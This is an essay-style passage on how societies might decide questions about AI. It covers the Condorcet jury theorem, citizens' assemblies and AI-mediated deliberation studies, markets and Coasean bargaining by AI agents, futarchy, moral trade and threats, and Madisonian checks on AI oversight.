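Condorcet's work of 1785 also contains a different argument for majority voting, which concerns accuracy instead of fairness. Suppose a question has a correct answer, each voter finds it with probability *p*, and the voters judge independently. With three voters and *p* = 55%, all three are right 16.6% of the time and exactly two are right 40.8% of the time, so the majority is right about 57% of the time. For 101 voters, the chance that at least 51 are right is

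*P* = Σ<sub>*k*=51</sub><sup>101</sup> C(101, *k*) *p<sup>k</sup>*(1 − *p*)<sup>101−*k*</sup>,

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of 101. Larger groups magnify a small advantage, but they magnify a small disadvantage just as much:

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 45% | 43% | 16% | 0.1% |

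Voters' independence matters as much as their competence. Suppose all the voters rely on the same safety report, which is sound 80% of the time. Each voter is right 65% of the time when the report is sound and 15% of the time when it is misleading, or 55% of the time overall. In a large electorate, the majority will almost always be right when the report is sound and wrong when it is misleading, so its accuracy levels off at about 80% however many more people vote.

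Condorcet's jury theorem does not support giving everyone a vote on technical questions. By majority vote, eleven independent specialists who were each right 80% of the time would reach the correct answer about 99% of the time, far more often than 101 voters who were each right 55% of the time. If a convincing falsehood about a model's safety were circulating, the wider public might do worse than chance.

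Condorcet's jury theorem does not support majority votes on values. Later evidence could confirm whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, but there is no comparable test for how much danger people should accept for faster medical progress. Nobody can therefore establish that voters are right about values more than half the time, as the theorem requires. Even someone who believes in moral truth would need a separate argument that most people tend to find it. A vote can still be a fair way to settle a question of values, but a large majority is not evidence that the result is correct.

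A ballot that mixes the two kinds of question is also hard to interpret. If the public votes against a release, officials can't tell from the result whether voters expected the model to fail or thought even a small chance of failure was too high. Officials could ask independent evaluators how safe the model is and let voters decide how much risk to accept, although evaluators also make value judgments when they decide how much evidence of safety is enough.

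### Minorities and the wording of the question

Majority voting lets people who care little overrule people who care a great deal, as when sixty people who mildly oppose releasing an AI system outvote forty who strongly support it. One reply is that democracies hold many votes, and a person who loses on AI may win on schools or housing. This helps when majorities shift from issue to issue, but it does little for a community that is always in the minority. Supporters of democracy usually want constitutional rights to protect such groups, which requires letting courts or other bodies overrule the majority.

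Voters could instead report how strongly they feel. But *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) raises the familiar problems that strength of feeling is hard to compare between people and easy to exaggerate. Counting only rankings avoids both problems but does not answer the minority's complaint.

Whoever writes the question for a public vote also has power over the result. "Should the government slow reckless AI development?" and "Should the government delay new medical AI?" could describe the same bill. An independent body could check the wording, and citizens could add options by petition. Bachmann and colleagues want people to decide democratically how much weight each group of stakeholders gets, for instance through a deliberative council advised by experts. But somebody must set up that council and choose its first question before any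 vote. Companies choose their questions too, and a public process at least lets outsiders see and challenge the choice.

### Who belongs to the electorate

A decision about powerful AI in one country can affect people who have no vote there. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and if they voted to permit a dangerous system, the other 96% would share the danger. This is awkward for the democratic argument, which rests on the claim that those who must live with a decision should have a say in it. Bachmann and colleagues accept that this extends to people in other countries and count everyone affected as a stakeholder, which for the most powerful systems could mean nearly everyone alive.

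No vote can settle who belongs to the electorate, because somebody must first decide who may take part in that vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. One answer is to use the electorates of existing states, but their borders were drawn for reasons unrelated to AI.

An assembly of governments would include more countries without necessarily giving their people a voice. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, counts 91 autocracies and 88 democracies worldwide. If each government had one vote, governments that their citizens cannot freely remove would hold a majority. Randomly selected panels would avoid this problem. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a proposal for public decisions about data, notes that such panels can include residents who are not citizens. Extending random selection to people abroad would require their governments' cooperation or a way to proceed without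 it.

Future people cannot vote. A country could appoint trustees to speak for them, but future people could not instruct or dismiss the trustees, who would therefore lack the accountability of elected representatives. Present voters can at least avoid decisions that their successors could not reverse. Caution is not always better for future people, however, because a long delay may also harm them, for example if a cure arrives a generation late.

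### Deliberation and the charge of ignorance

Most voters know little about how AI systems work, and they have little reason to learn when each vote is one among millions. Rose proposes that the public set values and priorities while experts work out how to implement them. Voters would then not need to understand the engineering, but they would still need to know what they would have to give up to pursue their priorities.

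The American system for allocating donated kidneys is an encouraging precedent. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe how patients, experts and advocates revised it through public consultation and agreed on a formula that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years, far longer than a frontier AI model remains among the most capable.

Supporters of deliberation want to inform a smaller group properly. In a typical citizens' assembly, organisers invite some 10,000 to 30,000 people at random and hold a second lottery among those who accept, so that the members match the population in age, gender and social background. The members hear evidence and discuss the question before making recommendations. The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma between mass participation, political equality and serious deliberation. A referendum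 allows mass participation and equality but involves little deliberation, while an assembly allows deliberation and equality among its members but includes only a few people.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to ease this trade-off with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. They tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). Participants, usually in groups of five, each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model wrote draft group statements. A second predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to choose which drafts to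 show. The members ranked these, criticised the winner in private, and then ranked new drafts written to address their criticisms.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups, with one member of each group serving as the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs trained by the researchers, so the result does not show that the machine would beat a professional. The machine's statements were also longer, about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

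Groups also ended less divided. More members moved to the same side of an issue, which widened the gap between the shares on each side by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the proportion that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. No such change occurred in a separate experiment in which people only read and rated one another's opinions. The machine may not be essential, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won.

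The statements gave minority opinions more weight than critics of majority rule might expect. Minorities made up 29% of participants in groups that disagreed, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29, which rose to 0.36 after the round of criticism. Even so, people's own positions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met online for three weekly sessions in 2023. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. The sessions left out the expert testimony and fact-finding of an ordinary citizens' assembly, and the machine did not check facts, so a group could agree on a statement that rested on a false belief. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether deliberation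 reduces ignorance.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested accuracy more directly. Groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, and the group could identify the right one only by combining what its members knew. An AI facilitator that did not know the answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of the groups with a facilitator, compared with 32.6% of those without one. Some of the gain may reflect a greater readiness to agree, since success required a unanimous choice and the groups with a facilitator reached unanimity more often. But groups with a shared facilitator also revealed more of their private information about the right candidate. The result supports deliberation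 on factual questions, where members know different things, but the researchers told participants what made a candidate best, which is what people disagree about in a dispute over values.

Evidence on opinions is more mixed. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports that opinions within groups converged most when members had first reflected on the issue with an AI system, although their opinions changed no more overall than those in the other groups. There is also disagreement about whether convergence is a good sign. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together without a fixed goal. Tessler and his co-authors reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that members may endorse it because they think the process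 was fair.

Minorities may fare worse with systems other than the Habermas Machine. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten public questions and had 18 language models summarise them. The summaries consistently under-represented minority views. The Habermas Machine chooses its statements by a simulated vote, which might explain the difference, but the two studies used different tasks and measures.

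Distrust of AI could keep some people out of AI-run deliberation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, described deliberative exercises to 1,850 people in Germany and randomly varied whether a human or an AI system performed each task. People were less willing to join when AI was involved, and expected the discussion to be worse. The effect was larger among those who saw AI as risky, so an AI-run assembly on AI policy might lose many of the people most worried about AI. Trust in AI can also be misplaced. In *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, a letter about the Habermas Machine, Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) suggest that participants may have trusted the system because it seemed objective, without understanding its designers' choices.

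AI mediation is also limited by how much time people have. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that a mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time, but participants would miss much of what deliberation was meant to teach them.

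### Designs for public control

Frazier proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions for AI models, and federal agencies would buy only models that followed one of them. AI companies and research organisations could submit candidate constitutions, as could members of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would help prepare the training, check submissions for serious risks and test models trained under each constitution. Later councils could keep, amend or replace the three constitutions.

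This would give citizens real influence over the values of the models the government uses. Frazier expects few companies to give up federal contracts and thinks other large customers would come to prefer the same standard. But companies could decline the contracts or offer other customers models with different values. The council would have no vote on whether anyone should build a more powerful model or on who may own it.

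A randomly selected council also satisfies only part of the case for democracy. Everyone would have roughly the same chance of selection, but voters could not remove a member who ignored them. The council's majority could also differ from the public's by chance. If the public were split 55% to 45% between two options, a simple random sample of 100 people would contain a majority for the less popular one about 13% of the time. Matching the sample to the population would reduce this risk somewhat.

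The council's voting rule could matter even more. Suppose 51 members wanted one kind of constitution and 49 another. If each member cast three votes, the 51 could choose all three constitutions, but if each cast only one, the 49 could secure at least one of the three by voting together. The second rule would accommodate disagreement by letting companies choose between constitutions that reflected different values.

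People now consent to the use of their data one click at a time, usually without reading the terms. *From Clicks to Consensus* proposes that randomly selected panels consider the terms and give or withhold consent on behalf of the whole group. If companies had to respect a refusal, the public could block some uses of its data in training, but it could not stop companies from training models on other data.

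*Building Political Superintelligence* suggests a constitutional convention in which companies, researchers, civil society and governments would negotiate binding limits on AI companies. It also suggests giving outside reviewers the power to halt a company's work, so they could stop a dangerous project, which Frazier's council could not. A company could promise to accept such reviewers if its competitors did the same. But the public would gain that power only if the delegates and reviewers answered to it, and the companies would first have to agree to the limits. The essay concedes that companies have little incentive to agree unless governments, customers or organised citizens put pressure on them.

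## The case for markets and bargaining

Supporters of markets think that most choices about AI don't need to be made collectively, because people can buy different things without agreeing on which is best. A novelist might pay for an assistant that describes violence in detail, and a family might pay for one that refuses to. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill on how people with different values might share the far future, warns that a majority could ban goods that matter little to it but a lot to a minority.

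Some supporters also distrust voters or officials. Townhall's columnist argues that fear tends to outweigh everything else when people vote on a new technology, so a society that voted on every advance would probably stop advancing. The columnist would keep democracy for deciding who holds power and how far that power reaches. This is a large exception, since it includes deciding who may build the most powerful AI. Worstall, writing for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, would rather give AI's new powers to people who want money than to officials who want to regulate. He thinks the people who want money will eventually have enough and leave everyone else alone. But some people want to own more than their rivals, and no amount of money will satisfy them permanently.

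### Prices and scattered knowledge

A planner who wanted to put computing chips to their best use would have to know what every possible user could do with them. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no planner could have such knowledge. He pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine stands idle or which ship is sailing half empty. This knowledge is spread across many people, and statistics leave it out because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. His argument applies to values as well as facts, because only individuals know how much their various ends matter to them.

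Prices let people act on this knowledge without anyone having to collect it in one place. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce, either because a source of supply has gone or because someone has found a new use for it. The price rises and users economise, although most never learn the cause. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn. The market for chips could work the same way. If hospitals found a valuable new use for chips, the price would rise, and a games company that could wait would put off its purchase without needing to know why the price had risen.

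The argument is weaker for decisions about dangerous models. Hayek accepted that well-chosen experts might be the best judges of scientific knowledge, and whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen is a scientific question. Prices also don't reflect the interests of people who neither buy nor sell, including bystanders the pathogen would kill. Finally, Hayek was defending competition, by which he meant planning by many separate people. He described monopoly, where planning is delegated to organised industries, as a halfway house between central planning and competition that few people like when they see it. An industry with a handful of leading laboratories is closer to monopoly than to the tin market.

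### Paying for what matters more

People who care more about a decision can try to compensate those who care less, just as the supporters of a model's release could pay its opponents to accept it. Suppose a town of 100 adults must decide whether to allow delivery robots on its pavements. The nuisance would cost 60 residents 1 unit each, where a unit might be $100. The robots would be worth 3 units each to the other 40, who find it hard to leave home. The proposal loses by 60 votes to 40, although it would do 120 units of good and 60 of harm. But if each of the 40 pays 2 units and the 60 share the resulting 80, each of the 60 receives 1⅓ units and comes out ⅓ ahead. Each of the 40 comes out 1 unit ahead, and nobody has had to decide whose wishes deserve more respect.

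Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl and others developed in the 2010s, tries to bring strength of feeling into the ballot itself. Each voter has a budget of credits to spread over many decisions, and *v* votes on one decision cost *v*<sup>2</sup> credits, so one vote costs 1 credit and three votes cost 9. Suppose the outcome is worth *u* to a voter, each extra vote has a chance *q* of changing the result, and a credit is worth *λ* if saved for other decisions. The voter does best by making *quv* − *λv*<sup>2</sup> as large as possible, which gives

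*v* = *qu* / 2*λ*.

If *q* and *λ* are the same for everyone, people cast votes in proportion to what is at stake for them. When each of the 60 casts one vote, each of the 40 casts three, so the robots win by 120 votes to 60.

Unlike the bargain, this vote leaves the 60 worse off, because nobody compensates them. It also rewards collusion. One person spends 9 credits to cast three votes, but three people casting one vote each spend 3 credits in total, so anyone who can recruit friends or invent voters gets the same influence for fewer credits.

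The bargain also depends on the 40 having money. If they live on state benefits and have nothing to spare, the 60 have no reason to agree. The robots stay out, as they did under the majority vote, although the 40 need them just as much. Quadratic voting with equal credits could still let the robots in. If votes cost money instead, and money mattered three times as much to the 40 as to everyone else, *λ* would be three times as high for them. Each of the 40 would then buy one vote, and they would lose by 60 to 40.

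The outcome also depends on who starts with which rights. If the robots were allowed unless the town bought them out, the 60 would pay at most 60 units to remove them, and the 40 would not give them up for less than 120. The robots would stay, and the 60 would receive nothing.

### Coase and bargaining by AI agents

The economist Ronald Coase is the main authority for the view that bargaining can deal with harm to other people. Econlib's *Ronald H. Coase* retells his example of a rancher whose cattle trample a farmer's crops. If the damage comes to $100 and a fence costs $60, a rancher who is liable will build the fence to avoid paying $100. If he is not liable, the farmer is better off paying him $60 for a fence than losing the crops. The fence is built in both cases, and the law only determines who pays for it.

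This argument comes from *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase 1960) and became known as the Coase theorem. As Medema (2020) states it, rational people who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient result whoever holds the rights at first. The result will be the same in every case only if two more conditions hold. Shifting wealth between people must not change which result is efficient, and a lack of wealth must not limit what people can offer for the things they value. The last condition does not hold for the 40 residents on benefits.

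Bargaining usually takes time and effort. In the town, 40 residents gain and 60 lose, which makes 2,400 pairs who might have to negotiate. Each of the 40 would like the others to pay, since the robots will serve everyone once they arrive. If each of the 60 has a veto, some may hold out for more than their share. If all 60 demand 2½ units each, the total is 150, which is more than the 40 stand to gain.

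Several recent proposals would use AI agents, systems that act on a person's behalf, to lower these costs. In a programme thesis for ARIA, a British public research funder, Obadia (2026) imagines agents that represent people faithfully and can cheaply find partners, negotiate and check that each side has kept its word. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. The agent of a family whose child has asthma quotes each diesel truck a price for using the street, and the truck's agent either pays or finds another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach hospital quickly, the other agents drop their prices to clear the road. Krier also expects agents to help people with little power bargain together. For example, the agents of 10,000 residents could agree almost instantly on a joint price for a factory's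 emissions.

For residents who hold out, Krier suggests a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, software turns the entries into one offer, and everyone receives the same price if the developer agrees. He thinks homeowners would then do best to answer honestly, because exaggerating might kill the deal. But if the price must satisfy everyone, the highest entry sets it. If each of the 60 homeowners would accept 1 unit and the developer would pay 2 per homeowner, one who enters 1.9 raises everyone's payment, including their own. Krier would therefore also charge people who habitually name extreme prices, for example by taxing them on the value they claim.

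Faster negotiation does not remove this difficulty. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation and cannot be sure that a trade is worthwhile. They proved that if both are free to walk away and nobody subsidises them, no procedure can guarantee that every trade that would benefit both takes place. An AI agent may bluff on its owner's behalf as a person would, possibly more effectively.

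Making bargaining easier can also create new problems. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to make searching and contracting easier, but also to cause congestion and hidden prices, and they leave the net effect on welfare open. For example, when AI lets people tailor job applications with almost no effort, employers receive so many that they find it harder to pick the right person. Shahidi and colleagues also expect false identities to become harder to detect, which would be a serious problem for quadratic voting. They distinguish agents that users bring from agents that a platform supplies, which may steer users towards whatever profits the platform. A person could therefore end up bargaining with a company through an agent that the company controls.

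Krier excludes the gravest dangers from his argument. Someone who intends to release a pathogen has no interest in bargaining, and he thinks the state must forbid technologies that would let one person threaten civilisation. The state must also enforce contracts and settle who holds which rights before bargaining begins. His proposal therefore supports decentralised decisions about noise, traffic or the manners of an AI assistant, but leaves control of the most dangerous models to the state.

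### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson proposes leaving values to voters and using markets to settle the factual part of a political dispute. In his system, called futarchy, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt a policy if betting markets predicted that it would raise that measure.

Suppose the measure runs from 0 to 100 and the policy would license a new class of AI models. Traders can buy an asset that pays $1 for every point the country scores in ten years. The asset trades in two markets. Trades in the first stand only if the policy passes, and trades in the second stand only if it fails. The exchange refunds everyone in the market whose condition is not met. If the asset costs $64 in the first market and $60 in the second, traders expect the country to score four points higher with the policy,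 so the government adopts it. Anyone who thinks a price is wrong can profit by trading against it, which gives informed people a reason to act on what they know.

Futarchy separates disagreement about values from disagreement about facts, but it does not resolve the disagreement about values. Representatives may disagree about how to measure welfare as much as they did about the licence.

The markets might also mislead. If traders expected the policy to pass only after good safety tests, the higher price might reflect the tests rather than the policy's effect. The problem is worse for extinction, because nobody could collect on a correct prediction that a model would kill everyone. Traders who care only about their winnings would ignore that possibility, and the price would make the model look safer than they believed it was.

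### Moral trade

People can also bargain over values directly. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this moral trade, which *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animal suffering, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks animals do not matter morally. Paul gives up meat, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other cares about more, and each thinks the world is better as a result.

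Even people who directly oppose each other can trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control, so their gifts would roughly cancel out. Both would rather send the $2,000 to Oxfam. The deal can still work if they have some disagreement about the facts. If each believes that their own campaign uses money twice as well as the other side's, each thinks the two donations together would help their own cause as much as $500 given to their campaign alone. They should still trade if each thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign. Donors who fund lobbying on opposite sides of an AI bill could make the same kind of bargain.

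For Ord, a voluntary agreement has to be better, by both parties' standards, than the default, which is what they would do without a deal. Where no single option meets this test, a lottery or a side payment may. For example, two people might achieve more by working together, but each might slightly prefer their own project to joining the other's. They could toss a coin to decide which project to pursue, or one could join the other's project in return for a donation to a cause of their own.

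The best-known trades involve votes. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched voters in safe states with voters in swing states. In 2000, a supporter of Al Gore in a safe state could vote for Ralph Nader while a Nader supporter in a swing state voted for Gore. This gave Gore a vote where it might affect the result, without reducing the national vote share Nader needed for federal funding. A federal appeals court later held that such swaps were legal. Repledge, a site designed to cancel out opposing donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity, closed before the 2012 election without completing any trades. The Federal Election Commission had split 3–3 on a request for legal advice.

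Moral trade requires two kinds of trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul has stopped eating meat, and also that he would not have stopped anyway. AI agents might check his shopping, and Forethought expects very advanced AI to make contracts practically unbreakable. But no contract can establish what Paul would have done without one, and even he may not know. Payment can also encourage bad behaviour. As Ord notes, someone who thinks animals have no moral value might take up eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop.

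Some people refuse to put a price on what they hold sacred. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, reports that offering people money to give up a sacred value can make them less willing to compromise, but that they are more open to exchanging one sacred value for another. Someone who thinks it wrong to build a machine more capable than humans might therefore refuse any payment to allow it, but accept limited development in return for a permanent ban on autonomous weapons.

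A trade can also be bad for people who are not party to it. Ord thinks harm to outsiders' values would probably not outweigh the gains if people of all moral views took part. That is less reassuring if only the owners of powerful AI can bargain, since they may represent few moral views.

### Views that always want more

The largest gains from moral trade may come from dividing resources that one side hardly wants. Forethought imagines a distant future in which most people have ordinary moral views and a minority are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a good society by its own standards, while the minority settled all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, because one galaxy is enough for the majority and the utilitarians care mainly about how much space they have.

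Groups with different values can also share the same resources. If one group values only bliss and another mainly wisdom, they could build a society whose members were both very happy and very wise. Forethought calls this a hybrid good. If each group would otherwise control half the resources, both gain from sharing only if the shared society is more than half as good, by each group's standards, as one designed for that group alone. At 80% both groups gain, while at 30% they do better to divide the resources.

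The shape of people's desires determines whether they gain from compromise. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve nature as it is, racing animal welfarists, who want to end suffering in the wild, for control of the first AI with general human-level abilities. Each side has a 50% chance of winning everything, which it values at 100, and otherwise gets 0. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, choosing those the ecologists care about least, and to keep examples of every species. If each side values this outcome at 60, both prefer it to the race. The table compares a certain half of all resources with an even chance of getting everything, as a share of the value of having everything:

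| Value of an amount *R* of resources | A certain half | An even chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| √*R* (each addition matters less) | 71% | 50% |
| *R* (each addition matters equally) | 50% | 50% |
| *R*<sup>2</sup> (each addition matters more) | 25% | 50% |

People whose values match the top row want to compromise, while those whose values match the bottom row would rather gamble. Tomasik thinks bottom-row values are rare.

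The middle row, where value is linear in resources, is the more serious problem for moral trade. Two groups with such values have no spare resources to offer each other, because each values every additional galaxy as much as the last. They can still gain if they want different kinds of galaxy or find a hybrid use of resources that both value highly, but Forethought thinks a good hybrid is unlikely when each view's best use of resources is highly specific. Superficial similarity between views does not help, since two people who both value worship but serve different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

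Linear desires could become more common as people grow richer and satisfy their other wants. Some would be altruistic, such as a wish to create as many happy lives as possible, but others could be for more shrines to oneself or a larger collection of galaxies. Forethought finds little sign that wealth makes people generous. It estimates that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year on their fortunes but give away about $50 billion. Many possible bargains might therefore disappear as people become rich enough to afford them. However, a view that needs only a small share of resources to be satisfied could be given that share with little loss to anyone else.

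### Threats

Contracts that nobody can break would let Victoria and Paul trust each other, but they would also let people make credible threats. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about how animals are treated and Alice does not. Alice commits to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob is likely to think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. In ordinary moral trade, by contrast, neither side thinks the other's power to make commitments has made things worse.

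Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, and would then steadily lose resources to people without such scruples.

Threats that people carry out could destroy most of the value of the future. Suppose 1% of all resources went into them, and each unit spent on harm did 100 times as much bad as a unit spent well did good. For every 100 units, the harm would come to 100 and the good to 99, so the future would be worse than nothing. Bad things could outweigh good ones in this way because suffering matters more than happiness, or because terrible things take fewer resources to produce than anything that would make up for them.

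Harm would also be decisive if good things could add only a limited amount of value and bad things were counted separately. A rich civilisation would soon reach that limit, and could then do nothing more to offset harm. If the harm had no limit, the total could fall indefinitely. If it had an equal limit, a large enough civilisation might reach both, leaving a total of zero at best. Forethought expects a good future to survive a modest number of threats being carried out only if good and bad are added together, with a limit on the total, and the bad does not weigh much more heavily. If the threats took up a large share of resources, most of the value could be lost even on views that give harm no special weight.

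A law against such threats is the obvious remedy, but Forethought doubts that all groups would accept one or that it would last. Those who profit from threats would have reason to oppose it, and someone would have to decide where hard bargaining ends and extortion begins. A laboratory that asks for money to delay releasing a dangerous model is offering a trade if it has the right to release the model, and making a threat if it does not. There is little public research on threats, partly because writing about them could encourage people to make them. Forethought nonetheless concludes that preventing them deserves great effort, even if it requires large sacrifices. The need to prevent threats is an argument against leaving groups with powerful AI to bargain without a common authority.

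### Wealth and equal starting shares

Markets weight people's choices by how much they spend, so a billionaire who would mildly enjoy a new AI system can outbid a thousand poor people who badly need the same chips. People who lost their wages to AI would also lose influence. Bargains between groups are similarly biased towards the powerful. Tomasik thinks this is unavoidable because a group that could win a fight will not settle for much less than it would expect to win.

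Krier accepts that starting wealth affects the result. A poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash, even if clean air matters more to him than the price suggests. Krier proposes making starting positions more equal. Governments could give everyone an agent to represent them and a basic allowance of computing credits to spend as they chose. Where a community's shared values are at stake, agents could negotiate with an equal vote for each person instead of money. In the town with the robots, a grant of 2 units to each of the 40 housebound residents would let them make the offer they couldn't afford before.

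The reply is partly right, because markets do not require inequality, and a society can redistribute wealth and then let people trade. But shares would become unequal again once trading began, and some people need more than others. The housebound residents, for example, might have to spend their grants on medicine. People would also disagree about whether to share out money, computing power or ownership of the AI companies, and how often to do it. They could not settle this by trading, because trade requires each side to own something already. Some public authority would have to take these assets from their present owners, including those who objected.

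## The case for dividing power among many institutions

An authority strong enough to take shares in AI companies from their owners and give them to the public could also keep the shares for itself. Pluralists would therefore divide power among bodies that answer to different people and can stop one another. They argue that divided power makes abuse harder, lets societies learn by comparing policies, and leaves room for groups with different values to live as they think best. Only the last argument depends directly on disagreement about values.

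### Restraining abuse

James Madison, one of the main framers of the American Constitution, thought a free society would always contain factions. In *The Federalist 10* (1787), he defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a passion or interest that conflicts with other people's rights or the community's lasting interests. He thought a government could prevent factions only by abolishing liberty, which would be worse than the factions themselves, or by giving everyone the same opinions and interests, which was impossible. He therefore looked for ways to limit the harm factions do.

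Voters can defeat a minority faction, but a majority faction can use the vote to oppress everyone else. Madison's remedy was a large republic with many different groups, where a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppression and would find it harder to act together if it did. If most families in a town depended on one AI company, for example, the company's supporters could control the town council but not the national legislature. On this view, disagreement protects people by keeping any one group from becoming a majority.

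In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison discussed how to prevent officials from abusing their power. He wanted the branches of government to be independent, so the members of each should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others, and should not depend on them for their pay. They would also need legal powers to resist the other branches and personal motives to use those powers. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. Dividing power between the national government and the states as well would give people a second protection.

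These conditions provide a test for AI oversight. An auditor who is chosen and paid by a laboratory, and who can only give advice, is not independent and has no means to resist the laboratory. A court-appointed auditor with the power to halt a training run might still hesitate to use that power if she hoped to work for the laboratory later.

Madison's argument would apply even to people who agreed about values, as long as some were tempted to favour themselves. It does assume that the separate bodies will not all fail together, and that blocking a good decision usually does less harm than allowing an abuse. Suppose three bodies judge proposals to train new models, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The results depend on whose approval a developer needs:

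| Approval needed from | Harmful proposals that go ahead | Good proposals that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One particular body | 10% | 10% |
| All three bodies | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| At least two of the three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any one of the three | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring two approvals works better in both respects than relying on a single body. When approval from any one body is enough, more harmful proposals go ahead than under a single body. Decentralised control has the same weakness, because a project goes ahead if any one actor favours it.

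The protection largely disappears if the bodies make the same mistakes. If half of each body's wrong approvals came from a flawed safety test that all three used, at least 5% of harmful proposals would pass even when all three had to agree. That is fifty times as many as with independent errors. Shared interests can have the same effect, for instance if one party controls the legislature, the regulator and the appointment of judges.

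Many vetoes can also cause paralysis, and who benefits depends on what happens when the institutions do nothing. A veto can stop a project if training a frontier model requires permission, but it can stop a regulation if developers may train whatever the law does not forbid. The United States is closer to the second case, since Congress has not agreed on which AI bills to pass. Someone who wants slower development therefore can't just ask for more checks and balances, because some of them would protect companies from regulation.

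Madison worried that a president with an absolute veto over legislation might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. A more limited power could reduce both risks. For example, a regulator could halt a training run for 30 days, and only a court could extend the halt. The regulator could then act quickly without being able to block a project forever.

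### Learning from parallel experiments

John Stuart Mill defended diversity partly as a way to learn. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that because people are fallible, society should permit different "experiments of living" that do not injure others, and learn from experience what each is worth. He attributed Europe's progress to its variety of people, classes and nations, which often tried to make one another live the same way but rarely succeeded for long. He contrasted Europe with China, which he believed had stood still for thousands of years. Few historians would accept that view of China today, but his argument from fallibility does not depend on it.

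The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how institutions try different approaches in polycentric systems, where many centres of decision-making are formally independent but adjust to one another through competition, contracts or shared ways of settling conflicts. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, Ostrom (2010) reports that when she and her colleagues compared police departments serving similar neighbourhoods, they never found a large department that outperformed smaller ones in direct services to residents. She recalls that many scholars had once thought it chaotic for a metropolitan area to have dozens of separate governments.

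Larger organisations still had a role, because metropolitan areas did better when a few producers supplied radio communications and laboratory analysis to many police departments. Similarly, AI policy could let hospitals and schools choose how to use AI while a few well-equipped laboratories test the models for all of them.

Ostrom later applied the idea to climate change. She considered a global treaty necessary but thought it dangerous to do nothing until governments agreed on one. Cities, states and firms could reduce emissions in the meantime, often with local benefits, and learn from one another's results. She also described how such efforts can go wrong. Factories can move to places with weaker rules, and some participants leave the costs to others. One review of 93 emissions projects found that most of the consultants hired to validate them lacked the necessary knowledge and spent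 only a few hours on each case. Some refrigerant makers could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying a by-product as from selling the refrigerants, and some appear to have made the by-product mainly to collect the credits.

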